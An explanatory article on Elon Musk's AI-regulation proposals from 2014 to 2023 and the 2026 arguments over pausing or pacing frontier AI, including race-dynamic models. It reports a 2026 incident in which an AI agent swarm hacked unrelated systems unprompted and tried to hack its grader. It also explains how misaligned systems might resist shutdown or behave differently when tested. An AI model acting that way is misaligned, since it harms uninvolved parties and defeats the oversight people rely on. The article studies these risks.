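# Elon Musk's calls for AI regulation and the arguments over pausing or slowing frontier AI

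## Who was calling for what, and why it became a dispute

Elon Musk heads the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Since 2014 he has warned publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity, and has suggested that governments oversee it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Over the same years he funded AI safety research and started AI companies himself. He co-founded OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, in 2015 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the business became SpaceXAI on 6 July, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (Constantin, 2026). The change to SpaceXSI has no date yet.

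Part of the dispute arises because Musk both sells AI and asks for rules on it, which invites the suspicion that he wants the rules for his rivals. But people also disagree about the demands themselves, and they no longer divide neatly into those who build AI and those who fear it. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development in September 2026, Musk replied "Dario is right", as Bates reported in *'Dario is right'* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed too.

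### Frontier models and the fear of losing control

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Only a few companies build such models, because training one takes enormous computing power. Regulators therefore use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model, as a rough measure of which models deserve attention.

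Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because engineers train a frontier model rather than write its behaviour line by line. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on tasks the developers have chosen. The scores measure behaviour, and different inner tendencies can produce the same behaviour. A model with high marks for correct answers may have learned to answer correctly or to produce whatever the grader accepts, and nobody can tell which until the grader makes a mistake.

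In a weak system, such a gap is a bug that somebody fixes. The worry is about systems that act on their own for long periods with access to other computers. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps its computing power and avoids correction. So a capable system with a slightly wrong goal could work against the people trying to switch it off, even without malice. If it can also tell a test from real use, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it will behave well in real use. Some researchers think this could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

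For years there was little evidence for or against this argument about what capable systems would be like. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites an incident earlier that year involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack into the program that graded its work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm, no worse aligned but more capable, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. This is a forecast by the head of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, though he adds that Anthropic had milder incidents of its own. The incident is good evidence that present methods do not reliably keep agents to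 their task, but much weaker evidence that people would be unable to stop them.

Amodei's other concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable ones. He dates a sharp acceleration to about the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to this. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, capability could grow faster than anyone's understanding of it.

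Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, lies at the far end of that process. The word now also has a much looser use. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing US federal agencies to write "superintelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Constantin notes that, for now, the new term covers whatever US law already defined as AI. Musk's plan to rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI follows the order and does not indicate how capable the company's models are.

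### Research, oversight, a slower pace, a stop

People who worry about AI ask for different things, and news reports often fail to distinguish between their requests. The mildest request is to fund AI safety research, which would place no limits on developers. People can support this research without sharing the alarm about AI. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, for example, signed a January 2015 open letter calling for it, although he thought one-sided media attention to the risks was hurting the field's reputation.

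Government oversight goes further, since it lets a public authority inspect AI developers and set rules for them. It need not slow them down, just as car makers work under safety regulation and still release new models every year. Amodei has long argued for AI regulation and testified to the US Senate on the subject in July 2023. Yet he writes that slowing AI down in 2023 "made little sense", because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

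A company can sign a voluntary safety accord and still oppose an inspector with legal powers. On the day of Trump's order, Musk and five other technology leaders signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

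A slowdown, or pacing, means continuing development at a deliberately reduced rate so that safety work can keep up. Amodei has advocated this since September 2026, and he also wants legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that the benefits are too large to forgo, and that careful developers can make the technology safe.

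A pause is a temporary stop to training models above a stated level of capability or computing power. A moratorium is a stop that governments impose, with or without a fixed end. The letter that Musk signed in 2023 called on companies to agree on a pause among themselves, and on governments to impose a moratorium only if the companies failed to do so. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes pausing AI research and development "as soon as possible" and then negotiating an international slowdown. The pause is partly meant to convince China that the United States is serious. If the talks fail, his fallback is for the United States to slow down alone.

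Lifland and Amodei agree that misaligned AI could do terrible harm, but they disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, far more than America's lead over China allows. Much of the disagreement over whether to slow down or stop depends on that estimate, and nobody has a reliable way of making it.

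### Musk's warnings and gifts, 2014 and 2015

Musk's interest in AI began with small investments. In June 2014 he told the broadcaster CNBC that he liked to keep an eye on AI, according to The Register (2014). He had invested in Vicarious, an AI company, for that reason. He had also joined the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge University.

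Musk became known as a critic of AI through a remark he made on 24 October 2014 (the date given by Silicon Republic) at a symposium of the aeronautics department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). An audience member asked whether he had any plans to enter the field of AI, according to the transcript in The Daily Dot. Musk said that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was probably AI. "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," he said, in the transcript that CSER published, and he compared AI developers to the man in the stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will keep the demon under control.

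Musk's remark about a demon made the headlines, but the sentence before it mattered more for policy. He said he was leaning more and more towards having regulators oversee AI, "maybe at the national and international level", to guard against doing "something very foolish". TIME reported this as a call for an international regulatory framework, which is firmer than what he said. He named no agency, proposed no rule and did not ask anyone to slow down. Little more than a year later, he co-founded OpenAI.

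Musk next funded research through the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit founded in March 2014 by the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. The institute makes grants and lobbies governments to reduce large-scale risks from technology, mainly from AI but also from biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Musk sat on its scientific advisory board. The institute later organised the 2023 pause letter, so his ties to it matter to anyone who suspects that the letter served his interests. His money was important at the start but much less so by 2021, when the institute had an endowment of $665.8 million.

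In early January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and circulated an open letter among the attendees. The letter, made public on 12 January, said that AI might help eradicate disease and poverty, and called for research on how to gain such benefits while avoiding the pitfalls. A twelve-page companion document divided the technical work into four areas. Verification covers whether engineers have built a system correctly, and validity covers whether they have built the right system. Security covers manipulation by outsiders. Control covers whether people can still correct a system after getting it wrong, which is the problem that worries those who fear losing control of AI.

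Tegmark succeeded in producing a letter that both people alarmed about AI and sceptics would sign. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking among the early signatories, along with all three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The Future of Life Institute eventually counted more than 8,000 signatures. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* described the signatories as pushing for "responsible AI oversight" but made clear that they were not calling for a ban. The word "oversight" was still an overstatement, because the letter called for research.

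Three days later, it was announced that Musk would give the institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme. In a statement reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and added that he agreed with them. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money was for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics.

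The first round of grants paid about $7 million to 37 projects, with additional money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under meaningful human control, and $1.5 million for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) shows that CSER, where Musk was still an adviser, shared in the larger grant.

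Hardly anyone in the field had reason to oppose this. Research grants took nothing away from companies building AI, and DeepMind's founders could sign the letter and carry on with their work. Oversight, slowing down and stopping all burden developers, and may burden some more than others. As Musk and others moved on to those demands, it began to matter who was making them and what they owned.

### Timeline, 2014 to 2026

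- March 2014: Tegmark, Tallinn and three others found the Future of Life Institute.
- 24 October 2014: Musk warns of "summoning the demon" at MIT and suggests regulatory oversight.
- 12 January 2015: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter on AI research.
- 15 January 2015: Musk's $10 million gift to the institute becomes public.
- December 2015: Musk, Altman and others found OpenAI.
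- January 2017: A conference at Asilomar, California, produces 23 principles for AI research, which Musk signs.
- July 2017: Musk calls AI a "fundamental existential risk", as reported in The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017).
- February 2018: Musk leaves OpenAI's board.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes the letter asking for a six-month pause, with Musk among the signatories.
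- July 2023: Musk announces xAI.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute publishes a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
- February 2026: SpaceX buys xAI.
- 6 July 2026: The xAI business takes the name SpaceXAI.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk agree, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026).
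- 29 September 2026: Trump signs the "superintelligence" order, and six technology leaders, Musk among them, sign the White House accord.
- 4 October 2026: Musk announces that SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI, as reported in Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).
- 30 November 2026: Amodei proposes principles for AI legislation, and OpenAI's leaders publish a pacing proposal of their own.
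- 1 December 2026: Lifland answers Amodei with a call for a pause as soon as possible.

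## The oversight Musk asked for, 2017 to 2023

Between 2017 and 2023 Musk repeatedly asked for roughly the same thing, a public body that would first find out what AI companies were building and then write rules for them. He made the request in interviews, posts and remarks to reporters, but he rarely gave details, and those he gave were not always consistent.

Musk may have started urging regulation earlier, in private. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that he used his only one-on-one meeting with President Barack Obama "to encourage AI regulation" rather than to promote Tesla or SpaceX. Obama had dinner with Musk in San Francisco in February 2015, a month after the $10 million gift.

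### From the governors' meeting to Bletchley Park

On 15 July 2017 Musk spoke to more than thirty state governors at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. In The Singju Post's transcript, Musk soon moved from jobs to calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and a rare case in which governments should regulate before the harm occurs. He also said that companies had to race to build AI or their competitors would crush them, so a regulator had to restrain all of them at once. According to e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he said regulators should tell the companies to "really pause and make sure this is safe". The companies could go ahead once the regulators thought it safe. Otherwise, they should "slow down".

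This would be a strong power, because a company would need a regulator's consent to continue its work, much as a drug maker needs approval before it can sell a medicine. But when two governors pressed Musk for specifics in the same session, he described something milder. He told John Hickenlooper of Colorado that the first task was to learn as much as possible about the technology. He told Doug Ducey of Arizona that he had in mind "a standard regulatory agency", which would first learn what AI developers were doing and then make rules to protect the public. GeekWire took him to mean a new federal agency, set up immediately.

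Musk was critical of regulation in general. Earlier in the session he had warned the governors that regulations are "immortal" unless somebody kills them. His example was an old rule, which he said many states once had, requiring somebody to walk a hundred paces ahead of a car with a lantern. According to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*, he also met privately with two other governors in Rhode Island, and they discussed letting manufacturers such as his own sell cars directly to customers.

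The speech drew criticism, and on a Tesla earnings call on 2 August Musk restated his request more cautiously. "Insight is different from oversight," he said, as Korosec reported in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He said government should at least have insight and could then decide which rules were appropriate, and that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI. But nine days later he posted that AI carried "vastly more risk than North Korea", which was then threatening a missile strike on Guam. Segarra (2017) reports in *Elon Musk* that Musk also wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate other dangers to the public.

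He repeated the two steps in March 2018 at South by Southwest, a technology and arts festival in Texas. *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018) quotes him calling for "a public body that has insight and then oversight" to confirm that everyone was developing AI safely. Engadget's *Witnessing the Church of Elon Musk* (2018) reports him saying that he did not normally advocate regulation, but that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes".

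In September 2018 Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it. "This was futile," he said, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He worried less than before, mainly because he had become more fatalistic.

Musk still asked for oversight. In an interview with another podcaster, Lex Fridman (transcribed as *Elon Musk*), he said he wanted to copy the US regulators of food and drugs, road safety and aviation. On 17 February 2020, after reading a magazine article about OpenAI, he posted: "All orgs developing advanced AI should be regulated, including Tesla." When asked whether national governments or global bodies should regulate them, he replied "Both," according to Digital Trends.

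On another Rogan episode, Musk said he wanted a government agency instead of an industry body because he worried about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying that firms can capture a government agency too, but are more likely to capture an industry group. He said significant risk would remain even with an agency.

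Politicians took up the subject in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. On 13 September Musk joined more than twenty technology and civil society leaders at a closed session of the US Senate's AI Insight Forum. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, asked who favoured regulating AI, and by Musk's account almost everyone raised a hand. Musk told reporters that AI needed a referee, as sport does. In Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’* he describes a process in which a group studies the situation and proposes rules, industry objects, the parties reach some consensus, and the rules become law. He thought an independent AI agency was likely at some point, but that Congress was "not yet" ready.

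Musk raised the idea of a referee again on 1 November at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government was holding the first international AI Safety Summit. He told reporters he hoped for a "third-party referee" that could watch the leading AI companies and "at least sound the alarm", William James reported for Reuters. The next day he discussed the idea on stage with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Musk said that even without firm rules or enforcement power, "simply having insight" and being able to warn the public would be very powerful. Sunak answered, "Hopefully we can do better than that," according to the transcript in Skeptic's *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?*.

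The regulator Musk proposed in July 2017 could hold a company back, whereas his November 2023 referee could only raise the alarm. This was not necessarily a retreat, since he had told reporters that September that he expected binding rules eventually, and he may have presented the referee at Bletchley as a minimum that 28 governments could accept. But anyone who quotes Musk as a supporter of AI regulation should specify which proposal they mean, because a company could readily accept the referee and still strongly oppose the regulator.

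### What he left open

A referee in sport enforces rules that the players already know, and can send a player off. Musk said at Bletchley that he did not know what the fair rules would be, and he never described an equivalent penalty.

Musk also did not settle who would have to answer to the agency. He told Fridman that it should oversee "anything related to AI", a scope broad enough to include spam filters. The 2020 post narrowed this to organisations developing advanced AI, including Tesla. At the Senate forum in 2023 he reportedly told senators not to worry about self-driving cars, which Tesla was developing, and to think about "deeper AI" and data centres big enough to see from space. That account comes from a person in the room, cited in Edgerton and Wasson (2023), *Musk Calls for AI ‘Regulatory Structure,’ Warns Congress of Risk*. He told Sunak that oversight should depend on the risk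 to public safety. An app that crashes on a phone is no catastrophe, he said, and the vast majority of software needs no such oversight, but "digital super intelligence" might. Regulating the most capable systems and leaving the rest alone is a sensible idea, but Musk never said how an official would decide which systems to regulate.

Musk was just as vague about what would make the agency act. In 2017 he said companies should wait until regulators thought it safe to proceed, but he did not say what evidence should satisfy them or who would have to produce it. Most of the law's practical effect depends on who has the burden of proof. Almost any frontier project could stall if the company must prove safety, since nobody has a reliable test for alignment, but a regulator that must prove danger will seldom stop anything.

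He also proposed no penalties and did not say whether companies would have to give the agency access. Without that requirement, the first stage may fail, because an agency that relies on voluntary disclosure will learn least about the companies with the most to hide.

The vagueness made it easy for people to agree with him, since supporting "regulation" in general committed them to nothing. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported that the executives at the Senate forum "loosely endorsed" the idea of regulation, but there was little consensus on what it would look like. Senator Josh Hawley complained that executives support the concept but balk at specific proposals (Communications Daily, 2023).

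### The argument for regulating before harm

Musk gave much the same reason for urgency every time, and it is the most substantial part of his case. His argument has roughly the following premises and conclusion.

1. Governments usually regulate an industry only after it has harmed people, and then they take years.
2. Advanced AI could harm a whole civilisation in a way that nobody could undo, and faster than governments usually regulate.
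3. Rules that arrive after such a harm are useless.
4. Therefore governments must have a regulator and rules in place before the harm happens.

Musk's main example for the first premise was seat belts. He said the evidence that belts saved lives was clear, but the car industry still fought a legal requirement. He was inconsistent about how long the fight lasted. He told Rogan in 2018 that it was more than a decade, and on the other Rogan episode he said both "for decades" and "ten to twenty years". The shorter figure fits the history better, since Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959 and US rules required belts in new cars from 1968. He also told Fridman that "hundreds of thousands of people probably died" because of the delay, which looks like a guess at the high end, since a belt protects only people who wear it. Still, the pattern he describes is real. He said the same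 of aviation and medicines, where companies cut corners and people died before the United States had agencies to stop them.

In 1976, however, the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines for genetic engineering experiments before the work had harmed anyone. The scientists themselves had raised the concern and briefly paused some experiments. This counts against premise 1 as a general law, but it supports Musk's conclusion by showing that early rules are possible. Such rules were easier to introduce in this case because there were few researchers and most depended on public grants.

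Hickenlooper took from Musk's talk another reason to act early, one that doesn't depend on a catastrophe. In KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he told NPR that once an industry has grown up, "everyone's got a self-interest", and regulating it means taking something away from somebody who already has it. His argument has held up well. A reporting duty that would have fallen on a few research groups in 2017 would, by 2023, have fallen on some of the most valuable companies in the world, which had considerable lobbying power.

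The second premise is much more contentious. Musk treated AI differently because, he told the governors, car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food hurt some members of society, while AI could hurt society as a whole. In his hypothetical example, an AI system told to maximise the value of a share portfolio buys defence stocks, bets against consumer goods and starts a war. It starts the war by hacking an airline's computers to send a passenger jet over a conflict zone and then tipping off one side that an enemy aircraft is overhead.

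No system could have done this in 2017, and the story isn't evidence of how likely such an event was. Musk's evidence was the speed of progress. AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, had just beaten the world's best player of the board game Go, years before many people expected. But a program that can win at Go is far from one that could start a war. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, had recently surveyed 300 leading researchers, and most of them thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away. He reported this in Scharping (2017), *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, and concluded that the problem needed no immediate attention.

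That conclusion is too relaxed even if Walsh's dates are right, because a government that needs ten or twenty years to regulate cannot wait until year 49 to start. Some of the dangerous abilities also came long before full human-level intelligence. In the 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents carried out the hacking part of Musk's story unprompted. The rest of the story, in which an AI system starts a war or takes control permanently, is still conjecture.

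If a harm is irreversible, premise 3 is true almost by definition. If smaller accidents come first, though, they could start the usual cycle of harm, outcry and regulation in time to prevent the worst. The 2026 attack offers some support for this hope, because lawmakers including Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for more regulation of AI models afterwards, according to Fortune. But a warning helps only if it comes early enough. "You can't take 10 years from the point at which it's dangerous," Musk told Rogan, and Amodei estimated the time left after the 2026 attack at 6 to 12 months. A legislature that starts from nothing at that point will probably act too late.

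The premises show that late rules would be bad, but early rules would be good only if someone can write a useful one before seeing the danger it is meant to prevent. The man with the lantern is an example of what happens when no one can. People afraid of a new machine regulated the wrong thing, and the rule remained after the fear had passed. Musk's best protection against this is his insight stage, because an agency that has watched the companies for a few years is less likely to make that mistake.

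That protection takes time, which by his own argument is short. When he complained to Rogan about slow regulation, he described an outcry followed by investigations, an "insights committee", rulemaking, oversight and finally regulations, over many years. Five years later, at the Senate, he recommended nearly the same sequence without the outcry. His proposal saves time only by starting earlier, and by then six years had passed since the governors' meeting without a US agency. A few weeks after the Senate forum, he said in London that AI capability was growing five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a slow insight stage would be spent studying systems that companies had long since replaced.

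His premises therefore support immediately giving a public body the legal power to inspect the leading companies, and some authority to act quickly if it finds something alarming. That is a narrower conclusion than "regulate AI now". The power to inspect imposes little burden and is hard to object to. After July 2017, Musk hardly ever discussed the authority to act.

### Objections and replies

Ducey, a Republican who had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, said at the governors' meeting that he was surprised Musk wanted rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He argued that if somebody had described a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, people would have demanded a ban, and nobody would have had natural gas. He asked what policymakers could do other than tell companies to slow down.

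Ducey feared that the government would regulate AI without understanding it. Musk agreed that it did not yet understand AI and said it should gain insight before making rules. He said only that the rules should ensure public safety, which left Ducey's second question unanswered.

In the same reply Musk raised an objection that Ducey had not made, that regulated companies would "move to China". He said they would not, and pointed out that Boeing still builds its aircraft in America. He is probably right that few AI companies would emigrate over a reporting duty. The harder problem is competition from companies already in China. The futurist Martin Ford, who thought Musk's fears legitimate but 30 to 50 years off, told Scharping that the United States could not afford to fall behind in a race with China. By 2023 Musk was calling this the biggest single objection he heard to regulating AI. He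 told Sunak that China was willing to take part in AI safety, and that without China the effort would be "pointless". If he meant that literally, the American agency he proposed in 2017 could not have worked alone.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, responded a week or so after the governors' meeting. In a live broadcast from his garden, he called people who drum up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". The quarrel contained little argument, because Zuckerberg addressed the predictions of doom but not the proposal for an agency, and Musk answered with an insult. The only useful result came on an earnings call a few days later, when Musk distinguished insight from oversight and complained of "straw man" versions of his views. Both men attended the Senate forum in 2023. Musk told reporters that he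 was still willing to fight Zuckerberg in a cage match, but that they had not spoken directly at the forum.

Facebook's head of AI, Yann LeCun, raised a more interesting objection, telling NPR that people who fear a robot takeover are projecting human traits onto machines. He said the desire to dominate goes with testosterone, not intelligence, and AI systems will have none. He may well be right about the desire, but the fear of losing control of AI does not depend on it. The program in Musk's share-portfolio story, for example, has no desire to rule anyone.

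The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, criticised the lack of detail in an interview with TechCrunch that July. He argued that a regulation either changes what somebody does or does nothing, and he challenged Musk to say which behaviour he wanted to change. He also suggested that they talk about regulating self-driving Teslas, which were already on the road. His criticism is fair for the second stage, for which Musk had given no details. It is weaker for the first, because companies had no duty in 2017 to tell the government about a new model, so imposing one would change their behaviour.

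Etzioni, who had signed the 2015 research letter and now ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, opposed a new regulator outright. AI needs regulation, he told Scharping, "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". He thought Musk's obsession with an existential threat distracted people from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. He wanted better public information about what AI can and cannot do, and research on "AI guardians", AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Oddly, he saw these as an alternative to Musk's first stage. Companies have reasons to slant what they tell the public, and a public body with the right to inspect their work could supply better information and run the guardians too.

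Walsh agreed with Etzioni that Musk was alarmist but drew the opposite conclusion, that governments should start regulating at once. He said they should begin with "the stupid AI we have today": biased algorithms, autonomous weapons, the loss of privacy and the distortion of political debate. People were still having this dispute six years later. In *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* (2023), Seal reported tensions at the Bletchley summit between those concerned with existential risk and those concerned with discrimination and misinformation. Ministers have to divide their time between the two concerns, but the laws needed to address them are compatible. The harms on Walsh's list are visible, which makes it easier for legislators to say what is forbidden.

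Many in Silicon Valley feared that regulators would crush innovation. Musk's companies already answered to regulators of cars, rockets and satellites around the world, and he told Sunak that he disagreed with probably less than one per cent of the rules he had to follow. He admitted that regulation would be annoying, but argued that nobody proposes playing sport without a referee. Tesla and SpaceX are decent evidence that an innovative company can survive heavy regulation, but weaker evidence about AI, because an AI regulator would not yet know what to measure.

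### What governments later adopted

Several governments have since created something like Musk's first stage. He was one of many people asking for it, and he should not be credited with the results.

Oversight began with reporting duties on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to notify the US government of training runs above a very high compute threshold and to share their safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to study and test frontier models, and the United States soon created its own. Sunak told Musk that the companies and governments at the summit had agreed that governments should ideally test models before release. The British institute resembles the observer Musk described at Bletchley, but it began without any legal power to demand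 access.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, go further and settle some questions he had left open. Both use training compute to help determine which models are subject to the strictest duties. Under the European act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, or face fines of up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

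None of these measures gives a regulator the power Musk described to the governors in July 2017, to hold a company back until the regulator thinks it safe to proceed. A frontier developer can train a new model and release it in Europe or California without anyone's permission, provided it does the required assessments and paperwork. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on government oversight of unreleased models. Fortune describes the order as a request that AI companies take part voluntarily.

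## Why a race could make AI less safe

Musk wanted a regulator to restrain every AI company at once because he thought no company could hold back on its own. He told the governors in July 2017 that a company that slowed down would have to answer to its shareholders. In e-Discovery Team's transcript, he imagines them asking, "Why aren't you developing AI faster?" when a competitor is doing so. Under that pressure, managers might press on even if they shared all his fears.

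In a race dynamic, each developer cuts safety effort because it fears that a rival will overtake it. Every developer may prefer that all of them be careful rather than none. But a developer that is careful alone falls behind, and a less careful rival builds the powerful system first. The careful developer then loses its position and makes the world hardly any safer.

Some heads of AI companies describe their own situation similarly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

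Musk also worried about races between countries. In September 2017 President Vladimir Putin told a group of Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" (recounted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Says Competing for the Best AI Could Lead to World War III*). A few days later Musk posted that national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3 imo". He added that an AI system might start the war itself if it decided that a pre-emptive strike was the most likely way to win (Futurism's *AI Goes to War* reprints both posts). He offered no argument for ranking competition over AI above other causes of war. Most of the theory about AI races concerns careless engineering, which is a different danger from war.

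### "Racing to the Precipice"

The standard model of an AI race, which predates Musk's remarks, comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI, so a team's precautions reduce its chance of winning. The AI works safely with a probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

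A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when enmity is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

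Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is 0.2 ahead. In equilibrium the leader wins, with a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the enmity is 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent.

The leader stops at a safety level of 0.5 because the laggard would undercut anything higher. At enmity 0.4, a rival's success is worth 0.6 to the laggard, so letting the leader win, with a 0.5 chance of success, is worth 0.3. To win instead, the laggard must make up the gap of 0.2 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. It would then have slightly less than a 0.3 chance of a success worth 1, so it gains nothing by undercutting. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the laggard would get 0.36 by standing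 aside and almost 0.4 by undercutting, so it would undercut. In general, if *s* is the leader's safety level and *e* is enmity, the laggard is indifferent when *s*(1 − *e*) = *s* − lead, which gives *s* = lead ÷ *e*. At enmity 1, a rival's success is worth nothing to the laggard, but to overtake a leader whose safety level is 0.2 it would have to drop all precautions and cause a certain disaster.

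The calculation changes if no team knows any capability, including its own. With *n* teams, each then wins 1 time in *n*. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1 case in *n* where the team wins. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

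| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams to the race usually makes disaster more likely. So anyone who founds an AI company to make AI safer, as OpenAI's founders did, starts by adding a competitor, which would usually increase the risk. Adding teams lowers the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters enough in deciding the winner. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

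Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know a rival is close behind has no reason to react to it. Knowing everyone's capability can make teams safer than knowing only their own when enmity between teams is low and skill counts for little, but never at full enmity.

The model measures a team's enmity by how bad the team considers a competitor's success compared with a disaster. If a disaster would kill everyone, a team has an enmity near 1 only if it regards a competitor's success as almost as bad as its own death. At enmity 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. So the alarming results apply to teams that hate each other or underrate the danger. The model leaves out the second case because it assumes that teams know the risk exactly. Companies seem more likely to underrate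 the danger than to hate each other that much.

### More companies, more regulation

In later models, companies divide a limited budget between speed and safety instead of just choosing a safety level. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) applies this approach to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In its model, when more companies share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. The paper concludes that mergers could improve welfare in some circumstances, which is at odds with the usual case for competition.

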